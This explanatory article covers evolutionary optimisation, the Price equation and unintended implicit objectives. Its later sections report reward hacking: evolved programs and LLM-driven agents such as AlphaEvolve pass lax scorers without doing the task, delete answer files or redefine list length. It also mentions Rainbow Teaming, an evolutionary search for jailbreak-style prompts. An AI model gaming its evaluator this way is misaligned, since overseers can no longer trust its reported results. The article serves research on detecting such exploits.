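# Unintended Implicit Objectives in Evolutionary Optimisation

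## How evolutionary optimisation works

Evolutionary optimisation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A designer who wants a good delivery route, robot controller or computer program writes a rule that scores any proposed solution. The method keeps a set of solutions, copies those with high scores more often than the rest, and makes small changes to the copies. Scores usually rise over many rounds. Traits that are not in the rule can also spread through the set. For example, programs may grow longer than their task needs, or solutions may become unusually hard to damage by random change. An unintended implicit objective is a quantity that is not in the designer's rule but that the whole process raises as if optimising it, even if this lowers scores somewhat.

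Eiben and Schoenauer's *Evolutionary Computing* traces the idea of applying Darwinian principles to automated problem solving to the 1950s. In the 1960s, Fogel and Holland in the United States and Rechenberg and Schwefel in Germany developed separate versions of it. These remained separate for about fifteen years, and researchers have treated them as variants of one technology only since the early 1990s.

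### One generation

Each proposal is called a candidate, and the candidates together make up the population. A candidate has a genotype, which is the stored description that the algorithm copies and alters, and a phenotype, which is the object or behaviour that the description produces. For a walking robot, the genotype might be a list of the connection weights in the neural network that drives its legs, and the phenotype would be its gait. In living things the environment helps to shape the phenotype, but most genetic algorithms fix in advance which phenotype each genotype produces, as Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) point out in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*. The algorithm makes random changes to the genotype but usually scores the phenotype, so two candidates with different genotypes can behave identically and get the same score.

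A run usually starts with random genotypes spread as evenly as possible over the search space, the set of all possible solutions. Each generation then goes through four steps.

**Evaluate.** The algorithm applies the fitness function, the designer's explicit rule, to every candidate and records the score. Eiben and Schoenauer say this step takes 99% of the computation in most real-world problems. They add that the fitness function is very often the algorithm's only information about the problem.

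**Select parents.** The algorithm chooses parents at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. A candidate can be chosen several times in one generation or not at all.

Variation operators turn parents into offspring that differ from them. Crossover, or recombination, combines parts of two parents' genotypes. Mutation makes a random change to a single genotype. Most mutations have to be small, because a search made of large jumps is just a random walk, but a few large ones help restore diversity late in a run.

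In the **replacement** step, offspring replace some or all of the older candidates. Generational replacement discards every parent. An elitist scheme always keeps the best candidate, so the best score in the population cannot fall, provided that a candidate gets the same score each time it is evaluated.

The loop ends when the computing budget runs out or a score is good enough.

### Four strings by hand

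A standard toy problem, Counting Ones, illustrates the steps. The genotype is a string of six bits and its score is the number of ones, so the best string is 111111. Here is a starting population of four, with each string's chance of being chosen as a parent in a single draw under the two most common selection schemes.

| Candidate | Genotype | Score | Fitness-proportional | Tournament of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
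| A | 110110 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| B | 011001 | 3 | 30% | 33% |
| C | 000101 | 2 | 20% | 17% |
| D | 010000 | 1 | 10% | 0% |

Fitness-proportional selection works like a roulette wheel on which each candidate's slice is proportional to its score. The scores add up to 10, so A, with a score of 4, gets four tenths of the wheel. If four spins select A, B, A and C, then D has no offspring and its genotype disappears.

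Pairing A with B and swapping their tails after the third bit gives 110001 and 011110. Pairing A with C and swapping after the second bit gives 110101 and 000110. Mutation then flips the last bit of 011110, making it 011111. The four new strings score 3, 5, 4 and 2. The best string now has five ones, up from four, and the average score has risen from 2.5 to 3.5.

Selection and the lucky mutation produced that gain. The parents drawn, counting A twice, have an average score of 3.25, so selection accounts for three quarters of the rise. Crossover doesn't change the average because it only redistributes the 1s the parents already had. The mutation accounts for the rest, but helpful mutations become rarer as the strings improve. In 011111, for example, one of the six possible single flips raises the score and the other five lower it.

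A candidate's score sets its odds of reproducing, but its reproductive success, the number of offspring it actually leaves, also depends on chance. Candidate A could expect 1.6 of the four places and got two, while D could expect 0.4 and got none. In TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, a classroom exercise that scores four five-bit strings by the square of the number each encodes, one string has an expected count of 0.58 and another 1.23, but the wheel gives each of them exactly one place.

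### How hard to select

Fitness-proportional selection was the most popular scheme for a long time, but it is sensitive to the scale of the scores. Adding 100 to every score in the table keeps the strings in the same order but lowers A's chance per draw to 25.4% and raises D's to 24.6%, which is close to no selection at all. Outliers cause the opposite problem. If one candidate scored 94 while the others scored 3, 2 and 1, it would win 94% of the draws. Eiben and Schoenauer warn that even careful rescaling will not always stop such a "super-individual" from taking over the population very quickly.

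Tournament selection avoids this by using only the order of the scores. The algorithm picks a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. The last column of the table uses tournaments between two different strings, so A wins whenever it takes part, D always loses, and adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes tournament size as the control on selection strength. According to *Lexicase selection in Learning Classifier Systems* (2019), a tournament of one amounts to random selection, and a tournament of the whole population always returns the best candidate. The same paper mentions studies in which the roulette wheel does about as well as tournaments once the scores are properly spread out, so the roulette wheel is not clearly worse, though tournaments are the usual choice.

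Truncation selection lets only the top fraction of the population reproduce. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, says that it often converges quickly but can reduce diversity. Every selection scheme faces some version of this trade-off between speed and diversity. If selection removes differences between candidates much faster than variation restores them, the population collapses into one narrow region while most of the search space is still unexplored. Practitioners call this premature convergence.

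Whether it does any harm depends on the fitness landscape, an idea the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1931. Each possible solution is a place on a map, and its score is the height of the ground there. Counting Ones has a single peak, and from anywhere else on the map at least one single-bit flip leads uphill. A rugged landscape has many peaks, and if a population has gathered on a low one, every small change may lead downhill. Landscapes can also have level ground. Of the 64 possible six-bit strings, 20 contain exactly three ones, and the fitness function gives all 20 the same score, so it doesn't favour any of them over the others.

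### The main families

Genetic algorithms, the tradition Holland began, traditionally evolve fixed-length strings, with crossover as the main variation operator and mutation as a secondary one. Genetic programming evolves programs or formulas, usually stored as trees, and the genotype can grow or shrink from one generation to the next. Evolution strategies, developed by Rechenberg and Schwefel, vary vectors of real numbers by adding random noise. Many modern versions adjust the probability distribution from which they draw candidates instead of keeping individual parents. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method practical for neural networks with billions of parameters. They trained a small language model with populations of up to 1,048,576, compared with a maximum of 1,440 in a well-known 2017 study.

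In the newest family of methods, a large language model generates the variations. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines an evolutionary coding agent as a combination of a task with an executable evaluator, a population or archive of programs, one or more language models that rewrite programs, and a procedure that chooses which programs feed later generations. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system samples a parent program and some others as inspiration from a database, then uses them to prompt a language model for an edit. It applies the edit, runs the resulting program through the evaluator, and stores the program and its score in the database. The user supplies the starting program and the evaluator.

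Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, call that evaluator the "fitness function" and ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most of them, the candidates were search programs. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, such as a graph with many edges and no short cycles, and was scored on the quality of that object. The model mutates a parent program by making edits that take into account the program's logic and any advice from the user, rather than by changing characters at random.

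Evaluating one candidate can take hours. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor to produce one bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale in July 2026, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists logistics, chip design and genomics among its early uses. Some recent systems drop the fixed loop. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent runs the search and an outside verifier does only the scoring, so the agent decides what to build on next instead of following a written selection rule.

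### Explicit and implicit fitness

In all of these systems, the chance to reproduce depends on a number computed by a rule that somebody wrote. In nature, a rabbit that finds food and escapes foxes leaves young without anyone scoring it. Mattiussi and Floreano (2003), in *Viability Evolution*, describe organisms' reproductive success as an implicit consequence of their existing and behaving in an environment. They write that the candidates in the experiments of the time, unlike organisms, did not copy themselves, so the experimenter had to determine, "at least partially", how well each one reproduced.

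The word "fitness" has two meanings. A population biologist can define a genotype's fitness as the number of offspring that an individual of that type can expect to contribute to the next generation, and estimate it afterwards by counting. An evolutionary algorithm assigns the fitness number first and uses it to decide how much each individual reproduces. Mattiussi and Floreano call this the fitness shortcut. They accept that genotype frequencies change in the same way under either order, because a type with twice the expected offspring spreads the same way whatever gave it the advantage. But they doubt that a designer can replace the countless circumstances that decide survival in the wild with a number assigned by hand and still get the inventiveness of natural evolution. They think an evolutionary algorithm is closer to Darwin's animal breeder, who ranks the animals and breeds from the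 best, than to natural selection.

Ranking candidates restricts what an evolutionary algorithm can represent. Darwin contrasted two dogs struggling over food in a famine with a plant at the edge of a desert. One dog's success depends on how it compares with the other, but the plant survives the drought or dies regardless of its neighbours. Mattiussi and Floreano keep the word "selection" for the first kind of event, call the second "elimination", and argue that a fitness function that puts all candidates in order can represent only selection. They mention Braitenberg's vehicles, simple machines that "live" on a table top. The experimenter copies them, sometimes with changes, and any that fall off the edge are eliminated. After enough rounds, most of the remaining vehicles will be good at staying on the table, even though they are never scored on it.

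Unlike the vehicles, a self-replicating program copies itself. Its instructions write its code into free computer memory, and variants that copy themselves faster or last longer become common without any fitness function. Because nobody chooses which traits to select for, unplanned traits are unsurprising.

Evolved programs can acquire traits that an explicit fitness function does not directly reward. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs of evolutionary coding agents, 59 of them on mathematical tasks such as packing circles, where the score measures the construction and not the code that produces it. By the end of those 59 runs, the best program had reached a median of 1.33 times its starting length and contained 1.70 times as many numerical constants. Some of the added code may have raised the score. In the other 62 runs, on competitive programming problems that began from large programs,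 length hardly changed.

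## Why an explicit fitness function does not fix what is selected

Code length was not part of the score in those 59 mathematical runs, yet the best programs got longer. That is puzzling if a fitness function settles what a population will become. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Only the score decides which candidates reproduce.
2. A trait spreads only if selection favours it.
3. The score measures the intended quality.

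Each of these three claims can be false, and unwanted traits can spread even when selection works exactly as the designer planned. The population can therefore move in directions other than towards the intended quality, although the three claims together seem to rule this out.

### How the premises fail

The claim that only the score decides what reproduces holds only under a strong condition. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) explains that a type's relative fitness equals its relative performance only if the performance function covers every force that changes how common the types are. Suppose a system scores many programs in parallel and breeds from whichever ones have finished. Two programs both earn a score of 5, but one takes a minute to run and the other takes ten. If the quick program's offspring are also quick,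 its line can go through about ten generations before the slow program gets its first score, so speed spreads even though it isn't part of the score.

Traits can also spread without any selection. For example, a population might consist of six-bit strings with five ones each, with parents chosen at random and one random bit flipped in every offspring. Five of the six possible flips replace a one with a zero, so zeros spread, and the average number of ones falls from 5 to about 4.3 in a single generation. This is a variation bias, which means that offspring differ from their parents in a consistent direction.

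Chance can have a similar effect. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticise biologists' habit of explaining every trait as an adaptation. They point out that a finite population can settle on one variant of a gene when selection favours none, and sometimes even when it favours a different one. Populations often end up with the worse variant if the population size multiplied by the strength of selection is around 1 or less. Even a helpful new mutation usually disappears. One with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of becoming established.

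A fitness function may not measure the quality its designer intends. In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, Toffoli (2000) imagines asking a genetic algorithm to design an optical camera. If the fitness function rewards only a working camera, the search has nothing to follow, because no early candidate works at all. The designer therefore has to reward intermediate steps, such as having a lens, a shutter, a light-tight box and a way to move the film. Toffoli warns that the result may look like a camera but not quite work like one.

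### Selection for and selection of

Even if luck and variation bias play no part and the score is perfect, traits that nobody wanted can still spread alongside the ones that earn the score. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains how with a child's toy. It contains balls of three sizes and a stack of disks whose holes get smaller from the top disk to the bottom one. All the large balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. When the toy is shaken, only the green balls reach the bottom. They get there because of their size, and their colour makes no difference. Sober describes this as selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness.

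Sober defines selection for a trait causally, as occurring if and only if having the trait makes organisms reproduce more successfully in that population. Selection of a trait requires only that the trait's bearers do better, for whatever reason. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, so selection for pumping blood was also selection of thumping. A neutral or even harmful trait can also spread because the gene that causes it has a second, useful effect, or because that gene "hitchhikes" to high frequency by sitting near a useful one on the same chromosome. The same can happen in an evolutionary algorithm, because copying a candidate copies its whole genotype, including the useless parts.

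Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini rejected this distinction in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They argued that if two traits always occur together, natural selection, which has no mind, cannot favour one over the other. They added that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants what falls through and a prospector panning for gold wants what stays behind. Sober grants that the user's purpose decides whether we say the toy selects small balls or large ones, but either way it sorts by size, not colour. Even though selection is mindless, experiments can show which of two linked traits matters. A geneticist can disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both, and compare how well the organisms survive and reproduce.

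An evolutionary algorithm does have a user with a purpose, but that purpose only determines which results count as a success. A designer who wants green balls might shake the toy, collect green balls and conclude that it selects for greenness. Those balls fell through because they were small enough for the holes, so if the small balls in the next batch are red, the same shaking will deliver red ones.

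The toy leaves out reproduction, which Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, regards as a serious weakness. Luque instead uses an animation that starts with one blue ball and one red ball of the same size. In each generation, every blue ball makes two copies and every red ball makes one. By the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones. No ball has died, but blue has grown from half of the population to 88%. A candidate's line can therefore shrink to a small minority without failing at anything, because other candidates leave more copies.

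In Sober's toy, colour and size go together only because the manufacturer painted the balls that way. Other traits are harder to separate. Gould and Lewontin's best-known example is the spandrels of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Resting a dome on four rounded arches always produces four spandrels, whether or not the builders want them. Artists filled the four under the great central dome with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for them.

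Gould and Lewontin think biologists often make the visitor's mistake. They cite an analysis of breeding experiments in which selecting mice only for body size also changed their brains. A 10% heavier body came with a brain about 3.4% heavier. An evolved program may likewise contain instructions that arrived with useful ones. Those instructions may become useful in later generations, but that would not explain why they first spread.

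### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price found a way to divide any change in a population's average trait into two parts, one from unequal reproduction and one from differences between parents and offspring. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. For a population of candidates, the derivation starts by giving each one three numbers:

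- *z* is its trait, such as program length.
- *w* is its relative reproductive success, the number of offspring it leaves divided by the average number. Across the population, *w* therefore averages 1.
- *d* is the average trait of its offspring minus its own trait. If an offspring has two parents, each gets credit for half of it.

A candidate's offspring have an average trait of *z* + *d*, and their share of the new generation is proportional to *w*. So:

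new mean = mean of *w*(*z* + *d*) = mean of *wz* + mean of *wd*

Subtracting the old mean of *z* gives the change:

change in mean = (mean of *wz* − mean of *z*) + mean of *wd*

The covariance of *w* and *z* is the mean of *wz* minus the product of their two means. Since the mean of *w* is 1, the expression in brackets is exactly that covariance:

**change in mean = Cov(*w*, *z*) + mean of *wd***

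Cov(*w*, *z*) is the selection term, which is positive when candidates with more of the trait leave more offspring. The mean of *wd* is the transmission term, which is zero if every offspring is an exact copy. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses the two terms to separate selection's contribution to a run from that of the variation operators. In the Counting Ones example, the selection term is 0.75 and the transmission term is 0.25.

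An average can stay the same even when selection removes half the population. Suppose four programs have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40, and only the middle two reproduce, leaving two offspring each. If *z* is size, its mean stays at 25 and the selection term is zero. Frank notes that *z* can be any measurement. If it is instead each program's squared distance from the mean size, its average falls from 125 to 25.

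The derivation assumes nothing about how selection or mutation works, so the equation holds for every population. Some critics dismiss it as a tautology for the same reason. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is an identity, but argues that writing a quantity in a different form can reveal hidden relations, as when statisticians split a total variance into components. Frank also accepts that the equation alone cannot follow a population through many generations, because each new generation has its own covariances. But Langdon and Poli, in *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem*, found that the covariance between gene frequency and fitness in the first few generations could predict the course of a genetic programming run.

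### How much of the change passes through the score

Price's selection term includes everything that makes reproduction unequal, luck among it. To isolate the contribution of the fitness function, fit a straight line that predicts *w* from the score *s*. Each candidate's *w* then equals 1 + *b*(*s* − mean of *s*) + *e*, where *b* is the slope of the line and *e* is the residual, the amount by which the prediction misses. Putting this into the covariance gives three parts:

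**change in mean = *b* Cov(*s*, *z*) + Cov(*e*, *z*) + mean of *wd***

These are the score part, the residual part and the transmission part.

Suppose four programs have sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and scores 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean size is 25, the mean score is 2 and the mean of size times score is 57.5, so Cov(size, score) is 57.5 − 25 × 2 = 7.5. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program's expected *w* is its score divided by the mean score, so the slope of *w* on score is 1/2 and the score part is 7.5 / 2 = 3.75. The mean size of the selected parents rises from 25 to an expected 28.75, although size is not in the fitness function. Tournaments between two different programs, with ties split evenly, would double the slope and raise the expected mean to 32.5.

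An actual draw rarely matches the expectation. For example, four spins of the roulette wheel might pick the program of size 30 twice and the program of size 40 twice.

| Size | Score | Expected *w* | Actual *w* | Predicted from score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 40 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The parents' mean size is now 35, a rise of 10. The slope of the line fitted to this draw is 1, so the score part is 7.5. The remaining 2.5 is the residual, which comes from the two programs that scored 2, because the longer one took both of their places. In a single draw this is luck, and luck also made the slope steeper than the expected 1/2. But if the longer of two programs with equal scores kept being selected for hundreds of generations, something other than the score would be favouring length.

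A residual can also appear because the relationship between score and number of offspring is not a straight line. Some selection schemes give the top candidates far more offspring than a line would predict. This problem can be avoided by replacing the line's prediction with the average number of offspring among all candidates with the same score, if enough candidates share each score.

The transmission part comes from the variation operators. Suppose mutation deletes a tenth of every program. In the expected case, selection raises the mean size to 28.75 and the deletions lower it to 25.875, so the transmission part is −2.875. Someone who recorded only the average would see it move from 25 to 25.875 and might conclude that little was acting on length. *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) connects an equation for program size to Price's theorem and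 uses the result to control growth.

Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, give two reasons not to assume that the parts are the effects of separate causes. One is that a covariance between a trait and reproductive success doesn't show that the trait causes the success. In the example, Cov(size, score) is 7.5 whether the extra length helps programs to score or merely accompanies something that does. So the Price equation alone isn't enough to distinguish selection for length from selection of long programs.

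Their other reason is that the effects of selection and transmission need not add up to the total change. Without the deletions, the mean size would have reached 28.75, so the deletions lowered it by 2.875. Without selection, it would have fallen to 22.5, so selection raised it by 3.375. Together these effects give an increase of 0.5, but the actual increase was 0.875. The two figures differ because selection favours long programs, which lose the most code when mutation deletes a tenth of each.

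Philosophers disagree about this analysis. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, thinks the comparison with imagined populations is poorly justified and prefers partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, defends comparisons of this general kind, but stresses that a regression only describes change without added causal assumptions. The dispute is less of a problem for evolutionary algorithms than for wild populations, because a designer can actually make the comparison. The designer can run the algorithm again from the same starting population, with random choice of parents or with exact copying.

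### When a tendency counts as an implicit objective

Showing that programs get longer establishes an unintended tendency. Calling length an implicit objective makes the stronger claim that the process raises length as if optimising it. A sceptic can reply that any process maximises something if we can choose the quantity afterwards. For example, if we number each population in a run by its generation, the run maximises that number perfectly.

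The objection is a good one, because people do choose such quantities afterwards. Toffoli observes that natural selection required only that the cheetah have some advantage over its rivals, which stealth might have supplied instead of speed. Evolution seems to have designed the cheetah "for speed", but people can say so only in hindsight. Some writers go further and apply the language of goals to selection in general. *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)* (Safron, 2019) treats preferences as selective pressures and vice versa.

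Gould and Lewontin describe a case where a story of this kind was not properly tested. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked it less each time. Barash argued that a male has most reason to fear a rival before the eggs are laid, but the males may have learned that the bird was a fake. He could have helped to separate these explanations by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. Other researchers failed to find the behaviour in a related species and suggested that replacement females were scarcer there, so males had to be less choosy. Gould and Lewontin question the value of a theory that no careful study can count against.

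A claim about an implicit objective should be tested in ways that could show it is false. One test is whether the population still follows the quantity when doing so lowers the score. As long as longer programs also score higher, a process that favours length and one that favours only the score will produce the same populations, just as sorting by size and sorting by colour give the same result in Sober's toy. The 59 mathematical runs do not distinguish between these processes. Runs in which longer programs scored worse but still spread would be stronger evidence that the process favours length.

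Whether length falls depends on how heavily the scores penalise it. If the four programs score 3, 2, 2 and 1, so that the longest now does worst, and mutation adds two instructions to every offspring, selection lowers the expected mean size from 25 to 21.25 and mutation raises it to 23.25. Length has fallen, and a tester might conclude that it was never an implicit objective. With scores of 2.5, 2, 2 and 1.5, however, selection lowers the mean only to 23.125 and mutation raises it to 25.125, so length rises even though this lowers the score. A large enough penalty can outweigh the process's tendency to increase length, so a tester should try penalties of several sizes.

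The other test is to remove the supposed cause of the tendency and see whether the tendency stops. In this example the supposed cause is that mutation adds more code than it deletes. If additions and deletions balance, the mean size under the milder penalty stays at 23.125, below its starting value, so the growth has stopped. If length had kept rising, the explanation would have been wrong, although length might still be an implicit objective with a different cause. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept this method for finding out which ingredient of whisky on the rocks makes you tipsy. You drink the whisky without the ice, then iced water without the whisky. Sober replies that biologists use the same method on organisms.

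Both tests need repeated runs from different starting populations. A harmful piece of code can spread through one run because it happened to be in the same program as a very useful piece. It would appear to pass the first test, since it spread despite lowering the score. In another run, the two pieces are unlikely to appear together, and without a very useful piece in the same program, the harmful one should usually die out.

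## Scores that differ from the quality that was wanted

Repeated runs can expose a trait that spread by luck, but not a flaw in the scoring, because every run uses the same fitness function. One way to picture the possible errors is to split a candidate's score into three parts:

**score = intended quality + misdescription + noise**

Misdescription is credit or blame that a candidate gets at every evaluation without deserving it. Noise is the part of the score that changes from one evaluation to the next, for example because different test questions come up. Selection acts on the total of quality, misdescription and noise. If the three vary independently, selection raises the average of each in proportion to its variance among the candidates, according to the score part of the Price equation. So when the candidates are about equally good and one gets a lot of undeserved credit, selection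 mostly increases undeserved credit.

Offspring inherit the code that gave a parent an undeservedly high score, so the gap between scores and the wanted quality can grow over the generations. They don't inherit a lucky draw of questions, but such noise still makes winners look better than they are and favours candidates whose scores vary a lot.

### Misdescribed fitness

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped they would develop limbs or crawl like snakes, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before the measurement began. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and many others from researchers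 in the field.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. It usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced tall towers that never moved, since a tower's centre of gravity is high from the start. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. These winners were long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. Such a creature kicks its foot off the ground, topples head first and swings the foot high into the air. Both fitness functions measured the height of one point on the body, which can be high without a jump.

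GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring code gave it and its peers full marks. The deletion gave that candidate no advantage over its peers, but selection no longer had any differences in score to act on.

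A scoring rule can also be sound while the code that applies it is faulty. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for less mechanical stress. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked with forces too large for the computer to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero. This counted as no stress, and terrible braking got a perfect score.

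Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories are not evidence of how common such exploits are. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) provide some rates in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They tested three evolutionary methods that use a language model to write the variations, running each method 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. They then checked whether the best programs had done the work, rerunning them where the logs were inconclusive. Three of the five scorers had accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

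| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 300 transactions | A schedule with 3 of them | 3 of 120 |
| Serving requests to a language model | Answers to 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Planning a data broadcast | A plan that delivered nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Planning a data broadcast | A false transfer price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |
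| Placing points to avoid small triangles | Nothing improper | 0 of 120 |

Exploits were uncommon on the transaction task, but researchers usually report the best of many runs. If each run independently has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 40 runs will, and that run then ranks first because its score is inflated. The best transaction program scored 5.06 times as high as the best program the model had written from scratch. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300 transactions, the ratio fell to 1.02.

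The scorers for the two geometry problems validate a program's output themselves, and no exploits turned up there. The language model that supplies the variation also seems to matter. With a different model and the same transaction scorer, all 118 winners that Oved and colleagues checked scheduled every transaction.

An evolved program can score well without doing its task if the scorer omits a single check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes evolving programs that save memory in language models. A model stores data about every token (piece of text) in its prompt, and the evolved program chooses which tokens' data to discard. On a test that required discarding 88%, two programs scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model that discarded nothing, but they had discarded nothing either. The original code put the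 most important tokens at the end of a list, then returned only that end. A mutation removed the step that shortened the list, so the programs returned all of it, and the scorer never checked its length. With that step restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0.

Mathematical scorers have gaps too. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited scorers that checked a condition only at separate points instead of across the whole function. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the scorer checks only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. One mathematician said the system had created a new type of list in which it "updated the meaning of length". If a scorer counts items using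 the list's own length function, it gets whatever number the program specifies. Random changes to characters would hardly ever produce this trick, but a language model can write it in one edit.

Some scorers are trained models, which make their own mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A classifier scored each prompt by the probability that the response was unsafe. Mutation produced prompts so unlike the classifier's training data that the classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the search filled its collection with prompts that did not make the model respond unsafely.

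### How an exploit spreads

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. How fast this happens depends on the selection scheme. For example, if one exploit in a population of 100 scores 5 and the other 99 candidates score 1, fitness-proportional selection with exact copying multiplies the expected ratio of exploits to other candidates by roughly five each generation, from 1:99 to 5:99, 25:99 and 125:99. The exploit makes up more than half of the population after three generations and 97% after five. A genuine improvement that raised the score by 10% would need about 49 generations to reach half.

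Tournaments slow the exploit's spread because they ignore how far its score exceeds the others. With tournaments of two, its expected share roughly doubles each generation at first, reaching about 47% after six generations and 92% after eight. A genuine improvement would spread equally fast on its own, but it would lose every tournament against the exploit. The exploit can still disappear by chance early on. In this example, it has about a 13% probability of leaving no offspring in the first generation. An elitist scheme prevents this because it always keeps the candidate with the best score.

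Systems like AlphaEvolve also show high-scoring programs to the language model as examples, so an exploit can influence the offspring of other parents.

In the worst transaction-scheduling run, Oved and colleagues found that the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. The programs differed as text, so counting distinct programs would have made the run look varied. Going down the list to find the best program without the exploit doesn't always work, and they had to drop three runs because the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive.

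An exploit can also replace a good solution. In a longer run by Poudel and colleagues, the best program at iteration 1073 scored 90.7, within about half a point of the best policy they had found by other means. By iteration 1264, a mutation had removed the cut in the token list of a program from another line of descent, which scored 95.6. The search discarded the genuine solution in favour of this program. The researchers had marked the mutated code as off limits, but the software did not enforce this.

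### The winner's curse

Noise can mislead selection even when the fitness function describes the intended quality perfectly. Suppose 100 equally good candidates are each scored once with independent, normally distributed noise. The chance that one candidate's score is less than *x* standard deviations above its true quality is Φ(*x*), the area under the bell curve to the left of *x*, so the chance that this holds for all 100 is Φ(*x*)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half when Φ(*x*) = 0.9931, so the median of the best score is 2.46 standard deviations above the true quality. The mean is 2.51.

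The top scorer among 100 equally good candidates looks about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise in the score better than it is, an effect called the winner's curse. The figure is 1.03 for the best of 4, 1.77 for the best of 16 and 3.85 for the best of 10,000. If every candidate has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, the top scorer among 100 will get about 80% on a 16-question test and 58% on a 256-question test.

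Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt an equation from animal breeding to work out how much. If true quality has standard deviation *s* among the candidates and the noise has standard deviation *e*, then on average the real fraction of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

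***h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)**

When *s* and *e* are equal, half of the lead is real.

Hu and Tang tested their model on loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each generation, the language model proposes four rewrites, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction on a set of test items. The final instruction's score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items when the loop used 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

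In theory, a loop like this can get steadily worse while showing only gains. If every rewrite lowers accuracy by one point and each comparison has independent noise with a standard deviation of five points, the best of four rewrites will look like an improvement 89% of the time. Hu and Tang saw some decline in exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their pre-registered ones.

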